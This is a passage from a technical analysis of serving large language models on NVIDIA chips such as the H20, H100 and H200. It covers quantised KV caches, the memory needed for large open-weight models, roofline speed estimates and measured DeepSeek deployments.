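Developers increasingly avoid the problem through *quantisation-aware* training, which rounds the weights while the model is still learning so that it adapts to the rounding. According to the company's technical report, as quoted in *BF16 when?*, a discussion on the page of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Moonshot trained the model this way from supervised fine-tuning onward, with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. An operator with old chips can run such a model in 4 bits without rounding the weights further.

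### Four-bit caches on Hopper

Operators can also quantise the KV cache, which makes room for more requests. Hopper has long supported 8-bit caches, but 4-bit caches were too slow to be attractive. Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, traced the slowness to unpacking the 4-bit values and found a way to avoid most of that work.

An H200 can issue about 33 trillion instructions and read 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so software can use only about seven instructions per byte if it is to reach full bandwidth. One of the 4-bit options in vLLM, another open-source serving program, uses 42. Another of these options waits for each step to finish before starting the next. On an H200 running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, decoding is 1.4 to 2.3 times slower with vLLM's NVFP4 cache than with an FP8 cache at batch sizes of 8 or more.

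Zhang's program makes three main changes:

- One group of threads does nothing but fetch data, while two others unpack and multiply what has already arrived.
- The software arranges the cache when it writes it, so that each thread later finds its values side by side and can pass them straight to the matrix units.
- It swaps the two sides of the multiplication. The cached tokens then fill the 64-row blocks that a few queries would leave mostly empty, and the queries take the short side, which needs only 8.

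The new program reached 67% to 75% of the H200's peak bandwidth with 32 to 128 requests. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, each vLLM decoding step was 1.12 to 1.64 times faster than with FP8 at batch sizes of 8 or more, and about equally fast with a single request. The cache held 2.87 million tokens instead of 1.76 million.

Capacity mattered more on larger models, whose weights leave less room for the cache. With short prompts and long answers, one H200 running the 8-billion-parameter model could sustain 1.23 to 1.32 times as many requests per second as with FP8, and one running a 72-billion-parameter model could sustain 1.67 to 2.20 times as many. Prefill was 7% slower, so services with long prompts and short answers did worse than before.

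Zhang also found that an 8-bit cache can severely reduce a model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, solved 71.2% of a set of math problems with a 16-bit cache and 1.6% with vLLM's standard FP8 cache. In this family of models, the keys in the first layer consist almost entirely of a constant that is the same for every token. The layer's single scale has to cover that constant, so rounding erases the differences between tokens. Keeping just the first layer at 16 bits fixed the problem.

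The 4-bit cache needed extra steps to preserve accuracy. Zhang subtracted the average key before rounding, which does not itself change the result because the model only uses tokens' scores relative to one another. He also spread large values across their neighbours and kept the first four tokens and the first layer at 16 bits. With these steps the model scored 72.0%, and repeated runs on five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters showed no significant loss.

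Results for very long texts are less settled. In a simulated retrieval test at 120,000 tokens, the full method lost about 10 points, although a different model running in vLLM stayed within 1.5 points of the 16-bit result. Zhang did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests, and other researchers have found that cache quantisation can affect this.

The speed gain may not carry over to the H20, which Zhang did not test. The H20's 32-bit arithmetic speed of 44 TFLOP/s implies about 22 trillion instructions per second, or 4.6 for each byte the 141 GB version can read from memory. The new program needs nearly seven, so unpacking would probably cancel much of its speed advantage over FP8, though the extra capacity would remain. The program also works only if at most eight query heads share the same cached keys, which rules out DeepSeek's large models.

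### The largest open-weight models of 2026

Anyone can check whether an open-weight model fits in memory, because its developer publishes the weights. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, with the experts in FP4 and most of the rest in FP8. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a total of 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that about 104 billion of these are active and that the weights take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

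Including the MXFP4 scale factors, the weights of V4-Pro take up at least 850 GB and those of K3.1 Pro about 1,490 GB. The table shows how many chips are needed to hold the weights alone, then how many whole nodes are needed with the same allowance for overhead and cache as before.

| Model at about 4 bits | H20 96 GB | H20 141 GB | A100 80 GB | V100 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 chips, 2 nodes | 7 chips, 1 node | 11 chips, 2 nodes | 27 chips, 5 nodes |
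| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 chips, 3 nodes | 11 chips, 2 nodes | 19 chips, 3 nodes | 47 chips, 8 nodes |

Both models therefore fit on every type of chip in the table, if the operator has enough chips and software that can unpack the format. None of these configurations is large for a data centre.

LMSYS confirms the count for V4-Pro on the larger H20. One node could run the model but had room for only one million-token request, while two nodes had room for four. The memory left for tokens depends strongly on the size of the weights. On two nodes, replacing 8-bit experts with 4-bit ones raised the number of tokens each chip could hold from 1.09 million to 4.87 million, because the 8-bit weights had left so little memory free. On four nodes, where each chip held a smaller share of the experts, the same change raised capacity by a factor of only 1.71. Storing some of the cache's bookkeeping more compactly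 then more than doubled capacity in both cases.

V4-Pro can handle such long requests because DeepSeek designed it around a small cache. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains, some layers merge the cache entries of every few tokens into one, and others merge far larger groups. The cache also keeps recent tokens uncompressed and stores most of its numbers in FP8. At a million tokens, it is about 2% of the size of a common 16-bit design. In a model with 61 layers, like V3.2, the common design would need about 250 GB for one such request, so a cache 2% of that size would need about 5 GB. Merging reduces both what the chip stores and what it reads, whereas V3.2's sparse attention reduces only what it reads. DeepSeek continued in this direction in September with a smaller model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

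Moonshot AI shrank the cache in a different way. According to its paper *Kimi K3*, 69 of the 93 layers in K3, the model from which the company developed K3.1 Pro, use a form of attention that keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. Only the other 24 layers store something for every token. If each of those 24 needs as much space as a layer of V3.2, K3 uses about 28 KB per token, compared with 70 KB for V3.2, despite having four times as many parameters.

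QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses K3 even further by storing the experts at 2.5 bits per weight. It fits on one node of H200s with room for about 700,000 tokens, and should also fit on one node of the larger H20. But Moonshot trained the model for 4-bit weights, and rounding them again to 2.5 bits is likely to reduce accuracy more than the 4-bit conversions above do.

The same check is impossible for the leading closed models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose their frontier models' parameter counts, and published figures are guesses. The open models are still a useful guide to what a near-frontier system requires. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, 问舟 reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a ranking based on real users' sessions, K3.1 Pro was first among open-weight models but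 thirteenth overall.

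## Estimating speed from bandwidth and compute

Once a model fits on a set of chips, the chips' datasheets give an upper limit on its speed. At each step, the chips have to read some number of bytes from memory and perform some number of operations. They can do both at the same time, so the step takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

step time ≥ max(bytes read / memory bandwidth, operations / peak arithmetic speed)

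Engineers call this the roofline model, after the shape of its graph. A chip's maximum speed rises along a slope set by its bandwidth, then levels off at a ceiling set by its compute.

### Ridge points

A workload's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte read. A chip's ridge point is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its bandwidth, in the same unit. Bandwidth limits any workload whose intensity is below the ridge point, and arithmetic speed limits any workload above it. The datasheet figures give these values:

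| Chip | Ridge point at 16 bits | Ridge point at 8 bits | Break-even batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 139 | – | 139 |
| A100 80 GB | 153 | 306 (integers only) | 153 |
| H100 | 295 | 591 | 295 |
| H200 | 206 | 412 | 206 |
| H20 96 GB | 37 | 74 | 37 |
| H20 141 GB | 31 | 62 | 31 |
| B200 | 292 | 584 | 292 |

The last column applies to decode with a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token. Each request requires two operations with each weight. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so the intensity is one operation per byte for each request in the batch, or two with 8-bit weights. The smaller format doubles both the intensity and the chip's ridge point, so the break-even batch size stays the same.

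An H20 therefore reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 requests and an H100 at about 295. The H20's slower arithmetic doesn't reduce its speed below 37 requests, but above 295 it falls behind the H100 by the full difference in their arithmetic speeds.

Patel and Singh point out that the ridge point rose from the A100 to the H100, which left more of decode limited by bandwidth. NVIDIA lowered the ridge point with the H20. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (StepFun, 2025) listed ridge points of 74 for the H20 and 591 for the H800 before Liu's analysis of the H20's ridge point, which he presents as the first. StepFun, a Chinese AI developer, was choosing chips for its own model.

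### One request at a time

DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model uses 37 billion parameters per token, or 37 GB at 8 bits. Eight 96 GB H20s can together read 32 TB/s from memory, so they need at least 1.16 milliseconds to read those parameters. This limits a single user to about 860 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.03 milliseconds.

Real systems stay far below this ceiling because the chips have to wait for each other. Under tensor parallelism, the chips add up their partial results in an exchange called an all-reduce, which happens twice per layer, or 122 times per token in a model with 61 layers. The next layer can't start until the exchange is finished, and with only one request, the chips have little else to do in the meantime.

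Liu measured about 33 microseconds for each small all-reduce on a working H20 cluster. At that rate, the 122 exchanges take 4.0 milliseconds, more than three times as long as reading the weights. Together, the two steps take about 5.2 milliseconds per token, or 195 tokens per second.

The delay was almost the same within a server as between two servers, so Liu attributes it to the time the software needs to start each exchange. Operators can reduce the delay with CUDA graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of GPU commands once and then replays it. Liu puts the delay at about 10 microseconds with this method, which would raise the eight-chip ceiling to about 420 tokens per second.

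Adding chips shortens the time for reading weights, but each exchange of data between chips then involves more of them and takes longer. Erdil (2025) shows in *Inference economics of language models* that beyond an optimal number of chips, adding more makes each user's answer slower. For a large dense model on that optimal number, the top speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes the model about 26% faster. Halving the communication delay makes it about 59% faster.

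This narrows the gap between old and new chips if the operator has enough of them. Erdil's fuller model, which includes network bandwidth and the time to start each operation, gives these top speeds for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and 8-bit weights:

| Chip | Tokens per second for one user | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 152 | 24 |
| A100 | 132 | 32 |
| V100 | 105 | 102 |

The V100 has 27% of the H100's bandwidth per chip and can reach 69% of its top speed, but it needs four times as many chips to do so. These figures are calculated and assume that the operator does not care about cost.

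Part of the gap between the speed a chip's bandwidth allows and its actual speed arises inside the chip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) measured decode on single chips, which involves no communication between chips. With one request and a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, an H100 reached 27% of the speed its bandwidth allows, and an A100 reached 31%. An L4, a small NVIDIA chip with 0.3 TB/s of bandwidth, reached 81%.

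Chen attributes this to the roughly fixed time the host computer needs to start each of the many small programs that make up a layer. On a slow chip, the memory reads take long enough to hide this time, but on a fast chip they don't. Chen tested this with CUDA graphs, which made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times. The result supports the explanation, but the explanation is incomplete because the H100 still reached only about a third of its limit. The H20 reads memory even faster than the H100, so the same overhead probably slows it too.

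*MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) combines all these losses into a single efficiency factor, which it multiplies by peak speed. The factor covers the time to start programs, slow chips and software overhead. This is convenient, but the factor has to come from the same type of chip and a similar workload. Using the L4's factor of 81% for the H100 would overestimate the H100's speed threefold.

### Batches on a mixture-of-experts model

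In a mixture-of-experts model, each new request can add experts to read, and a short derivation shows how many.

Suppose each layer has E experts and sends each token to k of them. If the choice is random, a given token misses a given expert with probability 1 − k/E. All B tokens in a batch miss it with probability (1 − k/E)^B, provided they choose independently. The expected share of experts that at least one token uses is therefore:

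share read = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B

DeepSeek's model has k = 8 and E = 256. For a batch of 64, the formula gives 1 − (31/32)^64, or about 87%, which matches Liu's estimate.

Converting this to bytes requires splitting the weights into two groups. The model's 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active parameters per token imply that every token uses the same 16.5 billion parameters, and that the experts, only some of which are used for each token, contain the other 654.5 billion. The next table applies the formula to eight H20s with 8-bit weights. It leaves out the KV cache, attention arithmetic and all communication.

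| Batch size | Experts read | Weights read (GB) | Reading time (ms) | Arithmetic time (ms) | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 865 | 865 |
| 8 | 22% | 163 | 5.1 | 0.25 | 196 | 1,570 |
| 32 | 64% | 434 | 13.6 | 1.0 | 74 | 2,360 |
| 64 | 87% | 585 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 55 | 3,500 |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 671 | 21.0 | 8.0 | 48 | 12,200 |

Increasing the batch from 1 request to 8 less than doubles total output, while increasing it from 64 to 256 multiplies output by 3.5. Mixture-of-experts models therefore benefit from very large batches.

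In a large batch, the chips read all 671 billion parameters but do arithmetic with only 37 billion per token, so each token adds about 1/18 as much arithmetic as in a dense model of the same size. This raises the H20's break-even batch size from 37 to about 670, and the H100's to over 5,000. Attention lowers these numbers considerably, as the section on context length below explains.

The formula assumes that all experts are chosen equally often, but in practice some are chosen more than others. The batch then uses fewer different experts, but the other chips have to wait for those that hold the popular ones. The load is uneven even when experts are chosen at random. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, simulated a batch of 64 on DeepSeek-V3 and found that the busiest expert received three times as many tokens as the average one.

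Small groups of tokens cause another problem on the H20. In a batch of 64, each expert receives only two tokens on average. Hopper's matrix units work on blocks of 64 rows, so a simple program would fill the other 62 with padding. Padding takes as much arithmetic as real tokens, so with 8-bit weights it raises the intensity to 128 operations per byte, which is above the H20's ridge point but well below the H100's. The H20 would then spend about 1.7 times as long on the arithmetic as on reading the weights. Programmers can avoid most of this padding by swapping the two sides of the multiplication, as Zhang did for the 4-bit cache.

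### The LIMINAL model

Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA studied the limits of decode with a model called LIMINAL. Like the roofline model, it takes the larger of the arithmetic time and the memory time, but it then adds the delays that the chips cannot overlap with other work, which are mainly communication delays.

Davies and colleagues model a hypothetical chip with the same 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth as the smaller H20, but 7.6 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. They calculate that eight of these chips could give a single user of DeepSeek-V3 at most 52 tokens per second, while the roofline ceiling for eight H20s was 860. Their figure is lower because LIMINAL counts all the model's weights as read at every step, even for a single request that uses only 37 billion of them. This makes the estimate far too low for a single user but about right for a large batch, and it is close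 to the 48 in the last row of the table above.

The estimate rises to 196 tokens per second with 32 chips and 661 with 128. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume three exchanges per layer at speeds based on specialised hardware, 0.2 microseconds each in small groups and 1.5 in large ones. If each exchange took the 33 microseconds that Liu measured, the exchanges alone would limit one user to about 165 tokens per second, however many chips the operator added.

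LIMINAL also leaves out software overhead. Davies and colleagues timed a large matrix multiplication for a single request on an H100. It took 736 microseconds, compared with LIMINAL's prediction of 146. For full models, LIMINAL's speeds were 1.6 to 2.3 times those from a detailed simulation of a commercial chip.

In small batches, the hypothetical chips used no more than 1% of their arithmetic capacity. A chip with the H20's arithmetic speed would use less than 8% of its capacity for the same work, so it would be just as fast.

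### Reading the prompt

Prefill needs about 74 billion operations per token for this model, two for each active parameter. Eight H20s perform at most 2,368 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a ceiling of about 32,000 prompt tokens per second. The ceiling for eight H100s or H200s is about 214,000, or 6.7 times as high.

An A100 fleet is at least as good as an H20 fleet at reading prompts, even though the A100 is four years older, provided the fleet has enough nodes to hold the model. At 16 bits, eight A100s have a ceiling of about 34,000 tokens per second, which would be about 67,000 with an 8-bit integer version of the model. The ceiling for eight V100s is about 13,500.

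These are again peak rates. Liu assumes prefill reaches half of peak speed and calculates how long users would wait for the first token of an answer to an 8,192-token prompt. They would wait at least 256 milliseconds with 16 H20s and about 38 milliseconds with 16 H100s. At this length, attention adds as much as 25 milliseconds on the H20s, and its share grows with longer prompts.

The gap is smaller for short prompts, because even a short one uses nearly all the experts, whose weights must be read from memory. Reading all the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds on a node of either H200s or 141 GB H20s, which have the same bandwidth. The arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt takes 9 milliseconds on the H200s and 62 on the H20s. If it fully overlaps with the reading, it adds no time on the H200s, and the H20 node is 3.6 times slower instead of 6.7. An H200 operator can regain the full advantage by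 processing several prompts together.

### Liu's model of 16 H20s

Liu's July 2026 study gives the most detailed estimate for the H20. He modelled two nodes of eight 96 GB chips running a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, in the two layouts from the previous section. The first splits every layer across all the chips, and the second divides only the experts.

For each layout, Liu calculated the time a step spends on memory reads, arithmetic and communication. The largest of the three is the shortest possible step time, which would require the chips to do all three at once. The sum is the step time with no overlap. A measured time between these two values shows how well the system overlaps its work, and a time above the sum means that something the calculation leaves out is slowing the step.

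The table gives his results in milliseconds for 64 requests of 8,192 tokens each. The middle column adds sparse attention.

| | Every layer split | Every layer split, sparse attention | Only experts divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10.5 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| Reading the cache | 9.2 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Arithmetic | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Communication | 8.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Step with full overlap | 19.7 | 12.8 | 15.3 |
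| Step with no overlap | 31.6 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| Most requests that fit | 70 | 70 | 644 |

In all three cases, arithmetic takes less time than the other two resources. The workload in the first case has an intensity of about 11 operations per byte. At 80% bandwidth use, the H20s use only 12% of their arithmetic capacity, and H100s would use less than 2%. Low arithmetic use is therefore normal in decode and doesn't mean the software is bad.

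With a single request, the first layout's speed limit is about 2.4 times the second's. In the first layout, each chip reads about 2.4 GB of weights, which takes 0.6 milliseconds, and the exchanges take 4.0 milliseconds. Some smaller items bring the total to at least 4.9 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to about 205 tokens per second. In the second layout, one chip has to read 19.3 GB alone, which takes almost 5 milliseconds, and the messages to and from the experts take another 7 milliseconds. That limits the speed to about 85 tokens per second.

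The second layout works better when there are many users, because it can hold about 644 requests instead of 70. According to Liu, companies with similar hardware and DeepSeek models have chosen opposite layouts because each layout suits a different number of simultaneous users.

A fully loaded H20 cluster can run short of arithmetic even in decode. Liu concludes that an H20 operator runs out of memory first, which is true of the first layout, where only 70 requests fit and arithmetic would become the limit at about 225. In the second layout, if his figures for 64 requests scale in proportion, a step with 644 would need about 30 milliseconds of arithmetic and only 20 of memory reads. Communication would also grow and could take longer than either.

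The study is mainly a calculation. Liu measured the communication delays on a real cluster but took the chips' bandwidth and arithmetic speed for the table from datasheets. Using measured speeds instead makes the calculated steps 15% to 24% longer. He planned to compare the calculations with measured step times for at least 12 combinations of layout, batch size and request length, but had not yet done so.

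### Context length and attention design

Increasing the batch size is the main way to raise the intensity of decode, but request length also matters. As requests get longer, their KV caches make up more of the data read from memory, and the intensity of the whole step approaches that of attention.

That value depends on the model's design. Many models use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share the same cached keys and values. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, this sharing results in 32 operations per byte of cache, according to StepFun. In DeepSeek-V3, all 128 heads share one compressed record, which raises the figure to 512. The higher figure suits the H800, whose ridge point is 591, but is far above the H20's ridge point of 74.

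Whether the H20 or the H800 runs attention faster during decode depends on the model. By StepFun's counts of operations and bytes at a context of about 8,000 tokens, attention for each Qwen token takes at least 0.20 milliseconds on one H20 and 0.24 on one H800. For each DeepSeek-V3 token, it takes at least 0.50 milliseconds on the H20 and 0.09 on the H800. The H20 is therefore slightly faster for Qwen but almost six times slower for DeepSeek-V3. StepFun had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it designed its own model's attention to fall between these two models, at 128 operations per byte, but the result follows from the models' published dimensions.

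Davies and colleagues calculate the effect on whole steps with 32 requests. For the dense 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, intensity falls from 63 operations per byte at about 1,000 tokens to 41 at 128,000. For DeepSeek-V3, it rises from 8 to 90 over the same range, passing the H20's ridge point between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens but staying far below the H100's. The H20's advantage in decode can therefore disappear on long documents if the model uses this kind of attention. Sparse attention cuts the arithmetic as well as the reads, so arithmetic becomes the limit later. In Liu's first layout, it raises the number of requests at which this happens from about 225 to 450.

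Storing the cache in 4 bits while still calculating in 8 doubles the operations per byte, an effect similar to that of DeepSeek's compression. For Qwen, this raises the intensity to 64, which is still below the H20's ridge point, so reading less data makes the H20 faster. For DeepSeek-V3, arithmetic already limits attention on the H20, so the smaller format only saves memory.

Prefill can also cross the ridge, from being limited by compute to being limited by bandwidth. In a long conversation, the serving software has often cached the earlier messages and needs to process only the newest one. Siavashi and colleagues tested an extreme case on an H100, with at most 16 tokens left to process. In their smallest test, the main matrix multiplications ran at 8% to 11% of the chip's peak rate, about the same as in decode. Caching therefore greatly reduces the kind of work the H20 does worst, though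 real conversations usually add more than 16 new tokens per turn.

### Speculative decoding

Operators can also make decode more like prefill with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. The large model can check them together because they are all available at the start, like the tokens of a prompt.

To check each token, the software compares the probability the small model gave it, q, with the probability the large model gave it, p, and accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

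If each guess has a chance α of being accepted and the small model makes γ guesses, a step yields (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens on average. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80% acceptance, four guesses yield about 2.95 tokens per step. In his model of H100s serving Llama 3.1 405B, speculative decoding raises the speed for each user from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost per token.

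With a mixture of experts, much of the gain comes from going through the 122 exchanges once per step instead of once per token. The bandwidth savings are small because four guesses use about 12% of DeepSeek's experts instead of 3%. The chips therefore have to read 95 GB instead of 37, which is 2.6 times as much data for 2.95 times as many tokens. With Liu's delays, eight H20s would need about 6.9 milliseconds for a step that yields 2.95 tokens, or 2.4 milliseconds per token instead of 5.2. A single user would get about 425 tokens per second instead of 195, before counting the time the small model takes.

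Speculative decoding helps an H20 less in large batches, because the chip must do the arithmetic for every guess, including rejected ones, and a full batch leaves it little compute to spare. StepFun expects DeepSeek-V3 to benefit least from such methods when an operator aims for high throughput, because its attention already has such high arithmetic intensity. An H20 operator therefore gains most from speculative decoding when few users are active, and may do better to switch it off when the batch fills up.

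## Testing the estimates against measured H20 deployments

According to the calculations, a node of H20s running DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model can process at most about 32,000 prompt tokens per second and generate at most about 195 answer tokens per second for a single user. Measurements from working systems show how close operators can get to these limits.

### DeepSeek-R1 on the 96 GB H20

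In September 2025, Zhang and colleagues measured Ant Group's service for DeepSeek-R1, which processes prompts and generates answers on separate nodes. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, a node could process 16,500 prompt tokens per second or generate 5,700 answer tokens per second.

Each prefill instance runs on one node, with every layer split across its eight chips. Spreading prefill over several nodes tended to make users wait too long for the first token. Decode uses the second of Liu's layouts on two nodes, so each chip handles attention for its own requests and all 16 chips share the experts. Ant Group pairs each decode group with two prefill nodes, so a full copy of the service uses 32 chips. The measured rates fit that ratio. With 1,536-token answers, as in the decode benchmark, two decode nodes finish about 7.4 requests per second, and the prompts for those requests would keep 1.85 prefill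 nodes busy.

The company offers three service levels, which differ mainly in how many requests each chip handles at once.

| Service level | Limit per token (ms) | Requests per chip | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per node | Tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 | 48 | 714 | 5,710 | 15 |
| Pro | 50 | 32 | 675 | 5,400 | 21 |
| Max | 30 | 12 | 423 | 3,380 | 35 |

The headline figure of 5,700 therefore applies to the slowest level. Serving each user at 35 tokens per second would yield about 40% less output from the same hardware.

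Several software changes contributed to these speeds. Running attention in 8 bits instead of 16 raised decode throughput by 16.9% at 56 requests per chip but did little for small batches. Swapping the operands in the experts' matrix multiplications, which reduces padding, added about 8% with two to four requests per chip and about 2% with more. Sending finished results to other chips while the chip was still computing the rest of the batch added 8% to 10% at 20 to 56 requests. Placing experts that tokens often use together on the same node added about 5% over ordinary load balancing. In prefill, 8-bit attention helped most with prompts of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens.

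The effect of speculative decoding depended on batch size. With one request per chip, guessing three tokens ahead instead of one raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 requests per chip, when arithmetic capacity was scarce, the same change cut throughput from 675 to 554 tokens per second.

The prefill result is 52% of the calculated ceiling, close to the half that Liu assumed. Decode is further from its estimate. At the Pro level, a user receives a token every 47 milliseconds. Each step yields 1.8 to 1.9 tokens, so a step takes about 88 milliseconds. The datasheets would suggest these times for its parts:

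- Reading the weights and the cache takes about 16 milliseconds.
- Arithmetic takes about 35 milliseconds, of which attention accounts for slightly more than half. Each step processes two tokens per request, the last accepted one and a guess.
- Traffic between the two nodes takes about 13 milliseconds at the network cards' rated speed.

If all of this overlapped perfectly, the step would take 35 milliseconds, and with no overlap it would take 64. The measured time is 88 milliseconds, so the calculation leaves something out. Uneven load on the experts may add time, since Ant Group's balancing only keeps the average load above 70% of the maximum. Padding could also add time, because each expert receives about 32 tokens per step and Hopper's matrix units work on 64 rows.

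An estimate based only on bandwidth would have been much less accurate. Sixteen milliseconds of reading for 32 requests implies 2,000 tokens per second per chip, three times the measured rate.

### Comparison with the H100 and H800

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes the usual comparison for these results, a deployment of DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s that reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node. These rates are 3.2 and 3.9 times the H20 figures, but the two tests differ in nearly every setting. DeepSeek's own figures for its H800s differ from both because they describe a day of real traffic.

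| | H20 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Ant Group | SGLang team | DeepSeek |
| Published | September 2025 | May 2025 | early 2025 |
| Model | R1 | V3 | V3 and R1 |
| Input tokens/s per node | 16,500 | 52,300 | 32,200 |
| Output tokens/s per node | 5,700 | 22,300 | 14,800 |
| Type of test | benchmark | benchmark | production |
| Prompt or cache length | 4,096 | 2,000 | 4,989 on average |
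| Nodes for prefill | 1 | 4 | – |
| Nodes for decode | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Requests per chip in decode | 48 | 256 | – |
| Time per output token | 67 ms | about 100 ms | 45–50 ms |
| Speculative decoding | yes | no | – |
| Network cards per node | 4 × 400 Gb/s | – | 8 × 400 Gb/s |

The deployments differ in ways the table does not show. Ant Group ran attention in 8 bits, while DeepSeek's official implementation uses 16, according to *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*. The SGLang team decided where to place the model's experts using data that resembled the test, but real traffic would not always match the placement data so well. The H100 software was also four months older.

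The table's figure for DeepSeek, 32,200 input tokens per second per node, excludes tokens that came from the cache. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives 73,700 with cached tokens included, and Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that these were 56.3% of the total. Comparing 73,700 with Ant Group's 16,500 would overstate the H800's lead by a factor of more than two.

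Some of the H100 tests are closer matches. At 4,096 tokens, an H100 node read 50,300 prompt tokens per second, 3.0 times the H20's rate. For decode at about 4,000 tokens, the SGLang team simulated speculative decoding by inserting delays and assuming that the model would accept 70% of guesses. The result was 17,400 tokens per second, also 3.0 times the H20's rate, at 59 milliseconds per token compared with the H20's 67. DeepSeek's production decode throughput is 2.7 times that of Ant Group's Pro level, at a similar time per token. In short test runs that DeepSeek published separately, its H800s read 62,700 prompt tokens per second per node and wrote 18,600, which are 3.8 and 3.3 times the H20's headline rates.

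An H100 or H800 node therefore does about three times the work of an H20 node on this model, in both prefill and decode. On their datasheets, these chips have 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed, which matters most for prefill, and 16% less memory bandwidth, which matters most for decode. The H20 does better in prefill than the datasheets imply because it uses its arithmetic units more fully. The H100 node reached only 23% of its peak arithmetic speed, less than half the H20's share, partly because work was spread unevenly across the model's experts. Simulating a perfect balance raised its speed by 18%. The H20 does worse in decode than the datasheets imply because the H100 and H800 have enough arithmetic speed to run much larger batches.

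The SGLang team used 256 requests per chip and split each batch in two so that one half could compute while the other communicated. This made decode about 25% faster at that batch size. Ant Group rejected the method for decode because it helps only at 64 or more requests, where an H20 cannot meet the latency limits.

Dividing a chip's throughput by its peak arithmetic speed measures how efficiently it uses its arithmetic, not how fast it runs a model, and favours chips with little arithmetic. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, use this measure and report that Huawei's Ascend 910 beats the published H100 and H800 results, with 4.45 tokens per second per TFLOP/s in prefill and 1.29 in decode. The H20 scores higher still, with 7.0 and 2.3, but the Ascend processes prompts 3.2 times as fast as the H20 and generates answers 2.9 times as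 fast at a similar time per token.

StepFun estimated cloud prices in July 2025 at $0.80 per hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800. The H20 generates 37% to 39% as many tokens as the H800 in production, and at those prices it costs 40% as much to rent, so the cost per token is about the same.

Newer systems have widened the gap in speed. In December 2025, vLLM's developers reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200 for DeepSeek models, up from about 1,500 in earlier benchmarks. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) reports 26,000 input and 13,000 output tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1 on the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell chips with fast links. Those rates are 13 and 18 times Ant Group's. A Blackwell chip has only about twice the bandwidth of the smaller H20, so most of the output gap must come from larger batches, 4-bit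 arithmetic and the links.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 141 GB H20

In August 2026, LMSYS published a second set of H20 results, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The figures come from six different arrangements of chips, so no single system achieves them all.

| Measurement | Nodes and chip version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One request, single node | 1 × 141 GB | 183–271 tokens/s |
| One request, service layout | 2 × 141 GB | 148–174 tokens/s |
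| One request, service layout, no speculation | 2 × 141 GB | 38–39 tokens/s |
| Reading a 256,000-token prompt | 2 × 96 GB | 8,450 tokens/s per node |
| Reading a million-token prompt | 4 × 96 GB | 43.7 seconds |
| Decode, 16 requests per chip, 4,000-token prompts | 2 × 141 GB | 4,670 tokens/s per node |
| Decode, 32 requests per chip, 4,000-token prompts | 2 × 141 GB | 6,080 tokens/s per node |
| Decode, 4 requests per chip, million-token prompts | 4 × 141 GB | 1,420 tokens/s per node |

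LMSYS compares the H20 system's 271 tokens per second with 383.7 on a B300 system, which is only 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth and, in the formats each system used, about 46 times its arithmetic speed. This is good evidence that arithmetic speed hardly matters when a system serves a single user.

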